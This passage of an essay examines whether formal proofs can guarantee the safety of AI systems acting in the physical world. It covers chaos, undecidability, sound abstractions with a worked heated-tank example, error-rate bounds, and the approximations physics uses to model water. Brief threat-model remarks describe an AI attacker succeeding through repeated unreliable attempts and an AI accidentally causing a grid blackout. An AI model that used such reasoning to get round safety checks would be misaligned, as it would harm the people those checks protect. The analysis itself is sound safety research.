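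*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes the two-week limit. It used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts for past weather, and the improved forecasts stayed skilful for at least 33 days. This shows that good enough starting conditions exist within the model, but a forecaster can't tune today's conditions to fit weather that hasn't happened yet. Machine-learned models may also lack the butterfly effect, the growth of tiny disturbances into large ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks whether such properties of accurate AI weather models are features or bugs. For a safety proof, a missing butterfly effect would be a bug, because a model that damps disturbances that the real atmosphere amplifies leaves out things that can happen, and a proof that relied on it could be wrong.

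### Dickson's first limitation

Dickson's essay lists five limitations of formal verification for AI safety. The first is that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and at best we can hope for guarantees about "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time". Dickson's main evidence is that self-driving cars still come with no proof that they won't crash, despite heavy investment.

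Dickson argues that even with a perfect model, a prover would need detailed data on the initial conditions, and that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. At the same level of detail, a map of the whole brain would fill about 1.4 million petabytes. It would still be a map of dead tissue, with no record of which cells were active.

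A proof that covers a range of starting states needs only enough data to show that the real state lies in that range. The proof about the surgical robot, for example, holds for every starting position on the safe side of the boundary, so it only requires a measurement showing that p is at least zero. This works well for the position of a tool, but nobody knows which ranges of brain states would be wide enough to confirm that a real brain's state lies inside them and still narrow enough to prove anything useful.

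Dalrymple and colleagues offer a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ for a model that may be wrong with probability ε at each of n steps. The "short periods" in Dickson's claim are a problem for this bound. With an ε of one in ten thousand, it falls from about 90 per cent for a thousand steps to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for a million. A controller that updates a thousand times a second takes a million steps in 17 minutes. The system may well keep working after that, but the calculation no longer offers any assurance. Keeping the bound at 90 per cent for a million steps would require an ε of about one in ten million, and evidence that the error rate is that low.

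Omohundro answered Dickson with the example of bridges. There are about five million in the world, and some have stood for hundreds of years. Engineers design them with equations, simulations and tables of material properties, and they know the range in which each is valid. He thought this gave far more confidence than a rough approximation over a short period. Habryka objected that the design rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. He expected that he could easily follow modern design principles while secretly designing a bridge to collapse.

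Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of adversary, and the record of bridges is weak evidence for that purpose. The record does refute the claim about short periods when nobody is trying to sabotage the structure.

### Systems whose future no algorithm can determine

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code, then stops if the prediction is "runs forever" and runs forever if the prediction is "stops". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the algorithm can't exist. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* if no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

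Moore showed that the same thing can happen to a single particle bouncing between curved mirrors. The infinitely many digits of the particle's starting position encode a program and its data. The mirrors stretch and shift the position so that each pass changes a few digits and moves the rest along, as one step of a computation would. Whether the particle ever reaches a certain region then depends on whether the program stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every starting point, even given the exact coordinates. Moore also cites earlier work on such behaviour in other systems, including a 1984 paper on partial differential equations by Omohundro, who evidently knew about this obstacle long before he proposed provably compliant hardware.

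*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no general algorithm can determine whether a quantum material has a spectral gap. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift the material out of its lowest-energy state, and it governs much of the material's behaviour at low temperature. The proof constructs a numbered family of model materials, each a square grid of particles in which only neighbours interact. Material number n has a gap of at least 1 if a certain computer program stops when given the input n, and no gap if the program runs forever. An algorithm that could tell the two kinds apart would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

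"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" also proves that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, there are materials for which the axioms cannot settle whether a gap exists. This bears on Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. That inference can fail for an infinite system. For example, a program may run forever even though the axioms cannot prove that it will, so the property has no proof and yet nobody can violate it. The inference is safer for a computer with a finite memory and a fixed program, because checking every state would prove any property that holds in all of them.

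A bound may be available even where the exact answer is undecidable. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for computing proven upper limits on the gap in the interior of an infinite material, away from any edges. With enough computing, these limits come arbitrarily close to the true value. The paper also proves that no general algorithm can produce lower limits that close in on the true value, or determine in advance how much computing a given precision will take. The designer of a device that is safe only when the gap is small can therefore, in principle, prove that it is small enough, but there is no general method for proving that a gap is large enough, although physicists have proved that some particular materials have a gap.

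Fluids can compute as well. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues constructed a steady flow in which a drifting particle can carry out any computation, so whether it ever enters a certain region is undecidable (*Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, 2020). The fluid has no viscosity and fills a curved space whose geometry they designed for the purpose. They then calculated that in a fluid with viscosity ν, the same flow dies away as e^(−νt). Even in infinite time, the particle travels only as far as it would have gone in time M/ν without viscosity, where M is the initial strength of the flow, so it completes a finite number of steps. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a version in ordinary flat space, but the construction tolerates only disturbances that fade quickly enough at large distances.

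These theorems don't show that any particular engineered device is unpredictable. They rule out a single method that works for every member of an infinite family, but it may still be possible to prove things about one member. Quanta Magazine's *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) points out that theorists might still be able to calculate the energy gap of copper. The theorems also require something infinite, such as an endless grid or a position with endless digits, and no laboratory object has either. In principle, one could list every configuration of a finite object, so these theorems don't rule out predicting it, but the list can be far too long to work through. A memory of only 300 bits has 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations.

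*Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) showed that even a small amount of random noise destroys a system's ability to act as a universal computer and makes its long-term statistics computable. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) proves that this holds for any amount of random noise in a compact system, roughly one whose possible states are confined to a bounded space. Every real device is subject to some noise from heat. The results apply to statistics, not individual paths, but a limit on the probability of an accident is a statistic. They assume that the noise is random, so they do not cover an adversary who chooses each disturbance.

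In Quanta Magazine, Moore cautions against concluding that undecidability has no practical importance, since scientists use infinite models to understand finite things, as when they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. Some materials modeled by Cubitt and colleagues appear to have no gap as the grid grows, until one suddenly opens at a size that no algorithm can calculate in general. Tests on small samples of such a material would mislead anyone who extrapolated to large ones. But the researchers call their models "highly artificial" and do not know whether natural materials can behave this way, so their result calls for care with exotic materials but gives little reason to distrust common ones such as steel.

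### Designing for predictability

Omohundro argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design software to be verifiable. For example, a loop that counts down from ten will obviously stop. Omohundro's argument addresses the concern that undecidability might matter more in data centres, which run real programs, than in a block of metal. However, provably compliant hardware would reject safe programs as well as dangerous ones if nobody had found their proofs.

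Engineers can design against chaos in much the same way. When the surgeon pushes steadily toward the boundary, the gap between two possible positions of the surgical tool changes as e^(gft/D). Since f is negative, the gap shrinks, and an error in the starting position matters less over time. Small errors also die out in digital circuits, because each logic gate pushes a slightly wrong voltage back toward one of two standard levels. This method works only for the parts that somebody designs, but a robot also has to deal with patients, weather and other people's machines.

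Neural networks are a difficult case because engineers choose how to train them but do not design their behaviour in detail. A reader of Dickson's essay doubted that anyone would find neat simplifications for complex minds built from such networks. Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems are probably hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that the systems stay within set limits.

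A proof can bound a system's behavior without predicting its trajectory. Lorenz's equations, a simplified model of convection, are a textbook example of chaos. Small errors grow so quickly that nobody can say where a solution will be after a few dozen e-folding times, yet a short proof shows that it eventually enters a certain ellipsoid and never leaves. General laws such as the conservation of energy provide bounds of the same kind. A safety guarantee needs only such a bound, so neither the size of the full quantum state nor the growth of small errors rules it out. However, the bound is useful only if it excludes the harmful states. For example, a limit on the strongest wind the atmosphere can produce does not show that a drone is safe if an ordinary gust can knock it down.

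### Whether a dangerous AI implies a predictable world

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, the world can be modelled accurately enough. This answers an extreme version of the objection from complexity, in which the world is too chaotic for anyone to model anything important. A successful planner must be relying on some regularities, and human modellers, or an AI working for them, might find the same ones. But there are several gaps between a model good enough for planning and one good enough for a proof.

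Feedback makes it possible to control a system without predicting it far ahead. When a light stick one metre long is balanced upright with a weight on top, its tilt grows by a factor of e about every third of a second. If it starts a ten-billionth of a radian from vertical and nobody touches it, it will be on the floor in seven or eight seconds. A juggler can keep it up for minutes by watching it and correcting each error while it is small. An AI that watches what happens and revises its plan can succeed in the same way, even in a world that neither it nor anyone else can predict far ahead.

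A verifier can use feedback too. If engineers know how hard the air can push the stick and how late the juggler's hand can move, they can prove that a given method of balancing keeps the stick upright. But they need to know those limits for certain, whereas the juggler only has to cope with the disturbances that occur.

A planner also has an easier task than a verifier. It needs only one plan that works, and it can choose one that avoids the parts of the world it can't predict. The verifier has to consider every plan the AI might adopt and every way that people and machines might respond. The planner also doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose that each attempt at an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success, that the attempts are independent, and that failures go unnoticed. Twenty-two attempts then give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker could therefore do well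 with a model that is right only one time in ten, which is far too unreliable for a safety proof.

A very accurate predictor might exist only as the weights of a neural network. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, a trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, and accuracy alone would not make it a sound abstraction of physics at Level 4.

The argument applies only to dangers that require reliable planning. An AI could also do great harm by mistake. For example, it could change a power grid's settings and set off a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. The AI's ability to cause the blackout would not be evidence that anyone could have modelled the grid well enough to prevent it.

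## How a simplified model can stay true to a detailed one

A safety guarantee needs only a bound, so a world model can leave out most of a system's detail as long as it still allows everything the system might do. Premise 3 requires a proof that the model meets this condition.

### The definition and the proof

Suppose engineers have two descriptions of one system. The detailed description has a set of states, *X*, and a rule, *f*, for what can follow each state. The simplified description has a set of abstract states, *A*, and its own rule, *g*. A relation, *a*, links each detailed state to the abstract states that describe it. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues call the simplified model a *sound abstraction* if

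*f* ; *a* ⪯ *a* ; *g*

The semicolon means "and then". On the left, the detailed system takes a step, and the relation translates the result into abstract terms. On the right, the relation translates the present state, and the abstract model takes a step from there. The sign ⪯ means that every result on the left is also a result on the right, so the abstract model may have extra results but may not miss any.

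The rules in the footnote give probabilities for the next state, but the condition is easier to read without them. Whenever the detailed system can go from state x to state y, and the abstract state β describes y, some abstract state α must describe x and be able to lead to β in the abstract model.

A safety proof for the abstract model also covers the detailed one. The designers have marked some abstract states as forbidden, so that every harmful detailed state has at least one forbidden description. Suppose the detailed system could start in state x₀, pass through x₁, x₂, and so on, and end in a harmful state xₙ. Then xₙ has a forbidden description. By the condition, the abstract model can reach that description in one step from some description of xₙ₋₁, which it can reach in one step from some description of xₙ₋₂, and so on back to a description of x₀. So the abstract model also has a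 path to a forbidden state. If the verifier has proved that no such path exists from any description of any possible starting state, the detailed system can't reach harm from any of those starting states.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention two other names for the idea, "reverse simulation" and "oplax coalgebra morphism". A coalgebra is, roughly, a set of states together with a map from each state to what can follow it. *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, an online essay, treats an abstraction as a map between two such structures that gives exactly the same result whether one takes a step and then translates, or translates and then takes a step. "Oplax" means that one result only has to contain the other. This weaker condition is useful in practice because a simplified model has usually discarded something that affects the next step, so no rule for it could give exact answers.

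The simplified model doesn't have to be smaller. A "lifted" model describes a system with a different and usually longer list of numbers so that its equations become simpler. *A Simulation Preorder for Koopman-like Lifted Control Systems* proves a similar inclusion for these models. When one lifted model simulates another, the first model's possible behaviours include the second's.

### Stacking one layer on another

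Dalrymple and colleagues hope to climb from elementary particles to machines through a series of approximate models. The definition permits this. Suppose *g* is a sound abstraction of *f*, and a still simpler model *h*, reached by a second relation *b*, is a sound abstraction of *g*. Then

*f* ; *a* ; *b* ⪯ *a* ; *g* ; *b* ⪯ *a* ; *b* ; *h*

The left-hand inclusion holds because *g* covers *f*, and the right-hand one holds because *h* covers *g*. Together they show that *h* is a sound abstraction of *f* under the original definition, with "*a* and then *b*" as the relation between them. Different people can therefore prove different layers at different times and combine the results.

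An atom changes far faster than a motor, so one step of the upper model may correspond to billions of steps of the lower one. The same line of algebra shows that if the upper model covers a single step of the lower model, it covers any number of them.

Every layer has to be sound, though, because one step that holds only usually, or only for typical arrangements of matter, invalidates the whole proof. The standard derivation of fluid behavior from molecular motion has such a step. It assumes molecular chaos, which means that molecules about to collide have uncorrelated velocities. Bounds also get looser with each layer. If each of ten layers makes the range of a predicted quantity 50% wider, the top layer's range is about 58 times as wide as it needs to be.

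### A heated tank

Consider a tank of water in a room at 20 °C, with an electric heater inside and a safety limit of 70 °C. Each minute the temperature T changes according to

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ − k(Tₙ − 20) + 5u

Here u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, and the heater adds 5 degrees when it is on. The number k is the fraction of the excess heat that escapes in a minute. The engineers don't know k exactly, and it may vary from minute to minute, but they have established that it always lies between 0.08 and 0.12. The controller may switch the heater on only when T is below 50.

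The temperature can take infinitely many values, so the engineers can't check them one at a time. They divide the scale into cells ten degrees wide, each including its lower end but not its upper end, and work out which temperatures the water can reach from each cell. They get the hottest result by taking the top of the cell and k = 0.08, and the coolest by taking the bottom and k = 0.12.

| Temperature now | A minute later, heater on | A minute later, heater off |
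|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 25 to 34.2 | 20 to 29.2 |
| 30 to 40 | 33.8 to 43.4 | 28.8 to 38.4 |
| 40 to 50 | 42.6 to 52.6 | 37.6 to 47.6 |
| 50 to 60 | (not permitted) | 46.4 to 56.8 |

The abstract model rounds each range outward to whole cells. For example, if the water is in the 40-to-50 cell with the heater on, it can stay there or move to the 50-to-60 cell. This rounding makes the model sound, because every change the equation permits appears as a move between cells. If the water starts in the 20-to-30 cell, it can only ever reach the four cells in the table. So T never reaches 60, and the tank stays at least ten degrees below its limit, whatever the controller does within its rule and however k varies.

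Now suppose the relay that switches the heater sticks in the "on" position while k is 0.08. Each minute, the heater adds 5 degrees and the water loses 8 per cent of its excess over room temperature. These balance when the excess is 5/0.08, or 62.5 degrees, so T tends to 82.5. If the relay sticks when the water is at 50, the water passes 70 within 12 minutes.

The error lies in the model's assumption that the heater is off whenever the controller signals it to be off. The water obeys the equation throughout, and no physical law has failed. This is a failure of premise 4 in the report's list, that the real device matches its description. A soundness proof relates one model to another, so it can't reveal a fault that is missing from both.

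An advocate of Level 4 could fairly reply that relay contacts stick because electrical arcs can weld them together, which follows from the known physics of hot metal. If the detailed model had included the contacts as pieces of metal carrying a current, a verifier could not have proved the tank model a sound abstraction of it, and the failed proof would have exposed the gap. But somebody would first have had to describe the contacts, including their alloy, their wear and the largest current they might carry, and those are facts about one particular relay.

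Once the engineers know about the fault, they can add it to the model and design around it. Suppose they wire in a second relay that cuts the power at 60, and the model allows either relay to stick at any moment, though not both. The heater can then still be on when the water is just below 60, but the water will reach 61.8 at most, so the proof is valid again.

### Soundness and precision

The tank model is sound but imprecise. It allows any temperature up to 60, though the table shows that the water can't get above 52.6 with the original controller. It also allows the water to stay in the 50-to-60 cell forever with the heater off, when in reality the water would drop below 50 within four minutes. The model is therefore enough to prove that the tank never overheats, but not that it ever cools down.

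Imprecision of this kind can produce false alarms but never false assurance. Suppose the engineers had used cells 25 degrees wide to save effort. One cell would run from 45 to 70, and since the heater may be on in part of it, a simple cell model would have to allow the heater to be on anywhere in it. In the model, the water could then go from just under 70 to just under 71, and the verifier would reject a safe tank. Dalrymple and colleagues write more generally that a more abstract model can make a specification easier to state and verify, but its predictions may be less accurate.

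A model should overestimate what the tank's surroundings can do, but not what its controller can do. If it included a cooling system the tank doesn't have, a verifier could approve a plan that relied on it. Control engineers therefore use versions of the definition that treat the controller's choices separately from everything else. Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024) compare several in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*. In the method they study, an engineer replaces a machine with a finite model, searches for a controller that works on the model, then converts that controller into one for the machine.

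The weakest of these versions, called an alternating simulation relation, requires that for each action in the model, the machine has some action whose every outcome the model covers. This guarantees a conversion exists, though finding the right action may take a lot of computing. A stricter version requires the same action to work from every real state in the cell. Conversion is then trivial, since a sensor reports the cell and the controller looks up what to do. However, the controller can't adjust its action within a cell. The tank's thermostat could work this way.

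Calbert and colleagues also prove a converse. If a way of connecting the model's controller to the machine works for every controller designed on the model, the matching relation between model and machine must hold. A model that is merely close to the machine is therefore not enough for an engineer who wants to be free to design any controller on it.

### Sets of behaviours and probabilities

In the tank model, k can be anything from 0.08 to 0.12, with no probability attached to any value. Computer scientists call a model *nondeterministic* when it specifies which behaviours are possible but not how likely each one is. Nondeterminism is easy to confuse with randomness, and Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote.

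The difference matters when the source of the variation isn't random. Suppose k is 0.08 when the tank's lid is closed and 0.12 when it is open. If a probabilistic model treated the lid's position as a coin toss every minute, the chance of the lid staying closed for twenty minutes would be about one in a million, and a verifier might dismiss the case as negligible. But someone could close the lid and leave it closed for twenty minutes. The proof above covers this case because it covers every sequence of values of k. However, a purely nondeterministic model can only show whether overheating is possible, not how likely it is.

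An *interval Markov decision process* combines the two. An ordinary Markov decision process has a list of states, a list of actions, and a probability for each possible next state. The interval version gives each probability a range, and the verifier assumes the least favourable values at every step. If the probability that the tank's relay sticks in any given minute is at most one in a hundred million, the chance of its sticking within a year is at most about 0.5 per cent.

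The ranges also cover differences between states in the same cell. With the heater on, water at 40 degrees has no chance of being above 50 a minute later, while water just under 50 is certain to be. Both are in the 40-to-50 cell, so the probability of moving up from that cell ranges from 0 to 1, which gives no information. Narrower cells would give narrower ranges, but the model would need more of them.

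Models of this sort are still a research subject. Ammann wants the Safeguarded AI programme's modelling language to handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and to drop the usual requirement that a system have finitely many states. In 2025 the programme abandoned a plan to fund specialised AI systems and focused on its mathematical tools instead. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that it would probably soon have many of the required skills anyway.

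### When a guarantee becomes vacuous

Engineers could try to protect themselves against faults they haven't thought of by adding a general allowance. In the tank, they might assume that up to W degrees of unexplained heat can enter every minute. The original controller, which heats only below 50, then has these upper limits:

| Unexplained heat allowed per minute, W | Highest temperature the model allows |
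|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6 |
| 1 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 57.5 |
| 4 | 70 |
| 5 | 82.5 |

Small allowances use up little of the safety margin. An allowance of 4 degrees uses up all of it, because the unexplained heat alone can hold the water arbitrarily close to 70. Covering a stuck relay takes an allowance of 5 degrees, and the verifier must then reject every controller, even one that never turns the heater on. The model is still sound, because it excludes nothing the real tank does, but the guarantee is now *vacuous*, meaning that the model allows so much that no useful system can be proved safe. Specifying the fault in the model and adding a second relay instead gave a useful guarantee, with a limit of 61.8.

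Guarantees can also become vacuous when the arithmetic ignores how quantities are related. Omohundro gives the example of computing x − x, which is always 0, when x lies between 0 and 1. A program that tracks only ranges, and not the fact that both x's are the same number, gets a range from −1 to 1. In a long calculation, such errors compound until the range covers everything. Splitting the input into ten pieces of width 0.1 narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. But if a building has 20 rooms and each room's temperature range is split into ten pieces, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and tracking every correlation among many quantities can take exponential time. Critics of provable safety expect this to defeat range-based proofs about large neural networks. Omohundro proposes leaving the network unverified and having it produce a simpler controller with a proof attached.

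### Whether useful sound models are feasible

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program for testing software, declined an invitation to co-author the guaranteed safe AI proposal. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each gap between them is a serious difficulty. On this view, requiring a world model only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend the time thinking directly about what could go wrong.

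Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model doesn't have to match the world exactly. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its exact value. A sound overapproximation, meaning a model that allows for every outcome that could really occur, is enough for a safety guarantee. It requires neither complete data on the starting state nor a model of every small-scale process.

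Her most ambitious example is a virus. Predicting how often an infected person will cough would take an impossible amount of measurement and computing. But she argues that to guarantee a virus won't infect anyone, one "just" has to model a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius for each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether the pair lets the virus in. She accepts that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

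The example shows how easily a model intended as an overapproximation can miss cases it should cover. HIV normally needs two proteins on the human cell, CD4 and a co-receptor, so a test that checked whether either one alone could admit the virus might pass HIV as harmless. A test that flagged any strong binding would catch it. But binding alone, as Ammann notes, is too broad a measure and would also flag many useful drugs. Making the model sound therefore requires biological knowledge that might be incomplete, and making it specific enough to be useful requires more of that knowledge.

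Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never intended synthesizers to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and synthesizers would make only those. This treats every unlisted sequence as dangerous, which is about as cautious as a model can be. It would work well for routine orders but badly for research, where the sequences are new. The proof also wouldn't cover the board's judgement about each entry.

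In a reply to Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible "risible", and complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing for feasibility but advanced AI when arguing for importance. The first criticism is too sweeping. The proof about the surgical robot covers every force the surgeon can apply and still leaves the robot useful, and control engineers routinely build sound finite models. But these models are sound relative to equations that engineers wrote down, and nobody has yet derived such a model for a whole machine from fundamental physics.

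The complaint about shifting domains is harder to answer. Ammann herself says that the approach suits well-understood systems that chaos doesn't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains, and she doesn't expect it to work for chatbots. She hopes that many narrow applications will add up to broad protection. That hope is reasonable for infrastructure, but it leaves open what protects people from an AI that acts through conversation or through some unmodelled part of the world.

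Better AI should help with part of the problem. An untrusted AI can search for cells that are narrow where it matters and wide elsewhere, because a program can check every answer. An AI can also suggest faults that engineers have overlooked, but checking the proof won't show that the list of faults is complete. Ammann expects that as proof search improves, what people have to trust will be concentrated in the specifications and assumptions.

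### The chance that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues' other answer is a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the model's chance of being wrong at each of n steps. The results below are for one-second steps and an ε of one in a million.

| Time in operation | Steps | Lower limit on the probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 86,400 | 0.92 |
| One week | 604,800 | 0.55 |
| One year | 31,536,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

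The rule applies only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step, given no errors at earlier steps. If engineers know only that the overall chance of an error in any given second is at most one in a million, the guaranteed probability of no errors over n seconds is 1 − nε, which is 0.91 after a day and 0.40 after a week.

The proposal suggests running an AI for a limited period and shutting it down unless the verifier approves another period. Renewing the proof daily doesn't by itself improve the weekly figure, because 0.92 per day over seven days still multiplies to 0.55. Renewal helps if the daily check can detect that the model has gone wrong, which is what a runtime monitor is for.

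Dalrymple and colleagues don't say where ε would come from. Their footnote begins with what "we have reason to believe", so ε could be a considered opinion. Testing could supply a firmer number. If a model makes no errors in N independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. Showing that ε is below one in a million per second would take about 35 days of error-free testing. A 99 per cent guarantee for a year of operation requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would take some 300 years of error-free testing, or a year on 300 identical machines.

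That is feasible for a heater, but it relies on the future resembling the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's clean record over a million miles may stop being a guide once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. An ε estimated from tests has the same weakness, and the formal proof that uses this ε can't remove that weakness.

Engineers can use failure records to estimate the probability of known faults. If each of the tank's two relays sticks with a probability of at most one in ten thousand over some period, and the failures are independent, both stick with a probability of at most one in a hundred million. The failures aren't independent if the relays come from the same faulty batch or sit in the same overheated cabinet. Records of accidental failures also don't show how likely an intelligent adversary is to make both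 relays stick on purpose. A list of everything the adversary could do is more useful there than a probability.

Fundamental physics does little to raise or lower ε. Theory and experiment agree on the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion, which is a reason to assign a near-zero probability to the laws failing. But that agreement has no bearing on how often relays weld shut or whether the model includes the relay.

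## What is assumed on the way from particles to materials

Fundamental physics does little to lower ε because a long series of simpler theories separates it from a relay or a tank of water. Physicists use these theories every day, but Premise 3 requires a proven limit on the error at every step.

Byrnes's example, the freezing of water, makes a good test, because anyone can check the answer with a thermometer.

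| Step | What physicists leave out | What supports the error estimate | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarks to nuclei | The inside of the nucleus | Estimates, and measured masses and charges | Nobody; the step is standard |
| Nuclei and electrons to forces between atoms | The electrons' slight lag behind the nuclei, and part of how electrons avoid each other | A proof for the lag; comparison with experiment and better calculations for the rest | The researcher who picks a formula |
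| Forces to a simulated liquid | All but a few hundred molecules and a few billionths of a second | Statistics and repeated runs | The researcher, or the software's default settings |
| Colliding particles to the Boltzmann equation | Correlations between particles | A proof for an idealized thin gas | The theorist who judges that a gas is thin enough |
| Boltzmann equation to fluid equations | The spread of molecular velocities at each point | A proof for smooth flows, in a limit | The engineer who picks the equations |
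| Fluids and solids to engineering tables | Grain, impurities and the history of the sample | Measurement | Standards bodies and engineers |

### From nuclei to forces between atoms

An oxygen nucleus usually contains 16 protons and neutrons, far more than physicists can yet simulate from quarks at their real masses. Chemists instead measure its mass and charge and treat it as a point. Because the nucleus is tens of thousands of times smaller than the atom, they can estimate the error this introduces and see that it hardly affects how water freezes. Byrnes gives gravity as a similar case. Calculations of water's freezing point leave out the gravitational pull between molecules because physicists know it is far too small to matter. It is more than 10³² times weaker between two neighbouring water molecules than the hydrogen bond, the electrical attraction that holds ice together.

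The next step is to calculate the forces between atoms. A proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the electrons rearrange almost at once when a nucleus moves. In the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, physicists therefore treat the nuclei as fixed and calculate the electrons' lowest energy for each arrangement of the nuclei. The result is an energy landscape that determines how the nuclei move. Mathematicians have proved that the error shrinks as the nuclei get heavier relative to the electrons, as long as the electrons' lowest energy level stays well below the next one. Water near its freezing point meets that condition, but some light-driven chemical reactions do not.

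Calculating the energy of the electrons is harder. Each water molecule has ten, and their joint quantum state soon becomes too large to store as molecules are added. Density functional theory avoids this by using only the density of electrons at each point in space. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that this density determines the lowest energy through an exact formula, or functional, but their proof doesn't supply the formula. Physicists therefore use approximate functionals, such as SCAN and revPBE-D3. Some of these contain numbers fitted to data on atoms or small molecules. Researchers still call the results *ab initio*, meaning that the calculations start from basic physical equations and fit no parameter to the result they predict.

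The best-known failure of density functional theory is that it underestimates the band gap of semiconductors, which is the energy it takes to free an electron to carry current. Silicon's measured gap is about 1.1 eV, but common functionals give about 0.6 eV. At room temperature, an error of that size would multiply the predicted number of free electrons in pure silicon by more than ten thousand.

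Byrnes sees this error as a sign of the field's honesty. Researchers knew for decades that the calculated band gaps were too small, but they did not adopt special corrections just because those gave bigger gaps. Methods that need more computation now do better. This is good evidence that researchers weren't adjusting their answers to fit the measurements. But they learned the size of the error by measuring real semiconductors, because the theory gave no bound on it.

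### The melting point of simulated ice

Simulating melting directly with density functional theory takes too much computing. Researchers instead calculate energies and forces for a couple of thousand small arrangements of molecules and train a neural network to reproduce them. *Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for four functionals, then finds the temperature at which ice and liquid water are equally stable for each one. It compares the results with those of MB-pol, a model of water based on more accurate quantum calculations for small groups of molecules. The table gives the melting points in degrees Celsius, first with the nuclei treated as classical particles and then with their quantum motion included.

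| Method | Classical nuclei | Quantum nuclei |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 38 | 57 |
| SCAN0 | 35 | 49 |
| revPBE-D3 | 25 | 40 |
| revPBE0-D3 | 23 | 30 |
| MB-pol | −7 | −11 |
| Real water | above 4.5 (inferred) | 0 |

SCAN predicts that ice would stay solid in a hot bath. All four functionals also get the direction of the quantum correction wrong. Water made with tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei behave more classically, melts at about 4.5 °C, so quantum motion must lower the melting point of ordinary water. The functionals predict that it raises the melting point by 7 to 19 degrees.

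Melting is a severe test because it depends on a tiny difference between two large energies. Judging by the measured heat of melting, an error of 0.23 thousandths of an electronvolt per molecule in the energy difference between ice and water shifts the melting point by one degree. Chemists commonly call a calculation accurate if its error is within 43 thousandths of an electronvolt. An error that large in this difference would shift the melting point by about 190 degrees. Real calculations do much better because most of their errors affect ice and water alike and cancel, but density functional theory gives no proven bound on the remaining error.

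The neural network adds its own errors. Li and colleagues list four machine-learned models, three of them neural networks, that were trained to imitate the same functional, revPBE0-D3. With classical nuclei, the models' melting points for ice range from −27 to 23 °C. The researchers traced one disagreement to the training data. With quantum nuclei, an earlier network trained without examples of ice gave −6 °C, while theirs gave 30 °C. When they trained a network of the earlier design on their own data, its results agreed with those of their network. A direct simulation with the functional also matched their network better. The earlier network's melting point was closer to that of real ice only because the network reproduced the functional less accurately. *Training Dataset Matters for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) also checks such networks against direct simulations, and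 finds that one training set covered too narrow a range of densities for ordinary liquid water.

### Whether physicists can see what they leave out

These results bear on a dispute between Byrnes and Habryka about simplifications. Byrnes held that when physicists simplify, they lose accuracy "in a legible way", so they can do a slightly more accurate calculation if in doubt. Habryka replied that physicists usually rely on measurements at the higher level to choose their simplifications.

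Recent work on water offers Byrnes good evidence. In *How reproducible are first-principles simulations of liquid water?*, O'Neill, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected published simulations that all used the same density functional, revPBE-D3. The results should have agreed, but the densities ranged from 0.860 to 0.991 grams per cubic centimetre, and the diffusion rates differed by over 20 per cent. The researchers repeated the calculation in six programs with much stricter numerical settings, and all six gave densities close to 0.930. In one popular program, about 80 per cent of the earlier discrepancy came from describing the electrons with too few mathematical functions. The rest came from a shortcut for the inner electrons that had been designed for a different functional.

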